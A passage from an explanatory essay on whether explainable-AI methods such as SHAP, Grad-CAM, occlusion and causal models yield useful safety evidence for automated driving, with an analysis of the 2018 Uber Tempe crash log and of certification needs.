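| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
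| Counterfactual (what change would alter the output) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written reasoning from a driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

The criteria belong to seven stages of safety work: identifying hazards, defining requirements, managing data, developing the model, verifying it, monitoring it on the road and investigating incidents. For each stage, the team calculated

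gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Causal methods here are structural causal models and causal tracing. Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain of cause and effect, a measured effect size, control for confounding, and a list of triggering conditions. Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the effect. The structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 on these criteria and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 5/8, or 62.5%. The gap is 50% for both data management and incident investigation. The team calls causal methods necessary where the gap is at least 30%, which is the case only at these three stages.

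Grad-CAM is admissible only for verification, while SHAP is admissible for both verification and defining safety requirements. "Admissible" means only that the method provides the right type of evidence. For example, a causal diagram could meet the criterion for a directed chain even if many of its arrows were wrong.

The comparison is useful because it makes an engineer state what an explanation is for. But the ranking depends partly on how the team read the standards. Where a standard calls for causal evidence, they used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's strict definition, in which intervening on a cause changes its effect. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves and propose that others repeat it.

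Their experiment shows that evidence of the right type can still be far from good. They took 1,996 real driving clips, made 39 disturbed versions of each using seven kinds of disturbance, and recorded how a vision-language-action model's planned path changed. They didn't run Grad-CAM, because it doesn't work with that model's architecture, and they didn't run counterfactuals or causal tracing either. They did run SHAP, but on a table of facts about each clip, such as the severity of the disturbance, so we can learn little from the results about SHAP heatmaps of camera images.

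Using a structural causal model, the team found that brightness, darkness and random noise affected the path. At their chosen significance level, they missed the effects of fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. A looser threshold added fog, and comparing the clean clips with the disturbed ones revealed an effect for all seven. The team attributes the missed effects to the statistical test, which performed poorly with small effects and sparse data. When they tried to identify the disturbance from signals further along in the system, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common answer.

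### Whether covering a patch is a causal test

Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question. Association asks what tends to go with what, for instance how often a network outputs "straight road" for pictures that contain blue sky. Intervention asks what happens when someone changes something, such as replacing the sky with cloud. Counterfactuals concern a particular case, for instance whether the network would still have output "straight road" for this picture if the sky had been cloudy. In Pearl's notation, the first two are

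P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x))

A network's output can correlate strongly with a feature that has no effect on it. If the straight roads in the data happen to lie under blue skies, a network that uses only the road pixels will still output "straight road" more often under blue skies, even though replacing the sky would leave its output unchanged.

Priyadershi and colleagues classify Grad-CAM and SHAP as associational and do not score occlusion. Calling occlusion associational would be unfair. Blacking out a region R is an intervention on the network's input:

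f(x with R filled in) = response under do(R = black)

Nothing can confound this comparison, because the network is a fixed program and the analyst controls its whole input. The result shows how the network would respond to that image if those pixels were black, but not how it would respond if they showed something else.

The label suits Grad-CAM better, since Grad-CAM never alters the image. SHAP is harder to classify because its formal definition relies on associations between the visible parts of an image and what usually accompanies them, but analysts who fill the hidden parts with grey are averaging the results of interventions.

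The Nvidia team describes its comparison of clean and disturbed clips as correlational, but the team added the disturbances itself, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than that label implies. It also detected more of the effects than the team's causal model did.

Occlusion still doesn't identify causes in the world, because it changes only the pixels in an image. Blacking out a car's brake lights in an image leaves their red glow on the wet road, whereas switching them off would remove it. ISO/PAS 8800 is concerned with a longer causal chain, such as low sun washing out the brake lights, the network missing the car as a result, and the vehicle braking too late. Occlusion tests only the middle of this chain. It can show that the network needs the brake lights to detect the car, but not that low sun caused a particular miss.

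Engineers could test more of the chain by swapping parts of images. Suppose a simulator renders the same street with and without low sun, and the margin in favour of "vehicle" is as follows.

| Image | Margin for "vehicle" |
|---|---|
| No low sun | 5 |
| Low sun | −1 |
| Low sun, with the brake lights from the first image | 4 |

In an invented example, low sun lowers the margin by 6, and restoring the brake lights recovers 5 of that, so most of the sun's effect passes through the brake lights. Running the planner on the original, low-sun and restored images would show whether the vehicle brakes in time in each case. An occlusion map could suggest which region to swap, but the evidence for the causal chain from low sun to braking would come from the swaps.

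### Explaining a crash

Kim and Joe propose using their maps after accidents. The best-documented crash of an automated test car is a good case for evaluating this proposal. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 2019. The car's log recorded how the system classified her.

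| Seconds before impact | What the system recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her; classified as "other" |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | "Other" |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, now in the car's path; a one-second delay before any braking begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends and the car starts to slow |

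The system had detected her in plenty of time, but each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's management of safety risks.

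A heatmap would have added very little. Kim and Joe's method needs a camera image, while the classifications in the log came from radar and lidar. A similar map for the lidar data might have shown that the "bicycle" classification at 2.6 seconds depended on the bicycle, but that would not have been useful. The discarded movement history, the missing allowance for people crossing elsewhere and the delay were all design decisions in the software around the classifier, so covering parts of a single image could not have revealed them.

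Priyadershi and colleagues say that evidence for incident investigation should locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known, and help to update the assurance case. These criteria help to explain why the log was so much more useful. It located the fault in how the system handled a changing classification. Knowledge of the design then made it possible to trace that symptom to its causes and identify specific repairs.

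Kim and Joe's proposal makes more sense for cars that leave no such log. The Tempe car's software was modular, so it had object labels to record. An end-to-end model may turn camera images into a path without labelling anything. Investigators could cover the pedestrian in the stored frames, run the model again and see whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the model was probably not responding to the pedestrian, although the covering itself could hide an effect. A change in the path would be more informative than a distance in the last hidden layer, because it shows what the car would have done differently.

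Vehicle rules help preserve some of what such a test needs. The new UN regulation requires vehicles to store safety-relevant data, according to UN News. The EU rules define an identification number for the approved software, which helps show which version a car was running, but someone still has to keep a copy of the network's weights.

Even with complete data, finding the cause can be difficult. In one of the Nvidia team's cases, artificial brightness put the planned path 32 metres off as the car approached a stop signal at low speed. SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the possible influences, and four of its top five were features of the path's own shape. The causal model pointed to a consequence of the disturbance instead of the disturbance itself. The driving model's written reasoning was the same with and without the added brightness, but the team had selected the case partly because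 of this. The team knew the right answer because they had added the brightness themselves, whereas crash investigators would not know it in advance.

### What developers and certifiers can use

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on AI, explanation methods and certification. They conclude that explanations can help developers find biases and failures, but expect them to have little effect on certification, which depends on complete and correct information about a system.

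Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but the reasoning is sound. The same method, with the same error rate, can be good enough for finding faults but not for approving a vehicle. If a developer investigates ten suspicious heatmaps and finds one real fault, the time was well spent and the nine false leads did no harm. But a certifier who relies on ten reassuring heatmaps may approve a dangerous car if just one is wrong.

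Published research focuses mostly on use by developers. Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on explainable AI for automated driving in 2024 and described five ways it could contribute to safety: models that people can understand directly, simpler models that imitate complex ones, monitoring, explanations produced alongside the driving decision, and validation. Priyadershi and colleagues drew on this review and another by Atakishiyev and colleagues, and found that SHAP, Grad-CAM and attention maps dominate model development and verification. Neither review included any use of structural causal models. The methods researchers have tried may not be the ones that have made cars safer.

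A fault found with a heatmap can still lead to evidence that a certifier can use. Suppose a heatmap suggests that a detector relies on kerbs. The developer edits the kerbs out of 2,000 images, and the detector misses 6% of the pedestrians, compared with 2% before. After retraining, it misses 2% with or without kerbs. The safety case can include these error rates and the edited images, so that an assessor can repeat the test and the developer can rerun it on every later version of the network. The heatmap can be left out, because the test results don't depend on whether it was faithful.
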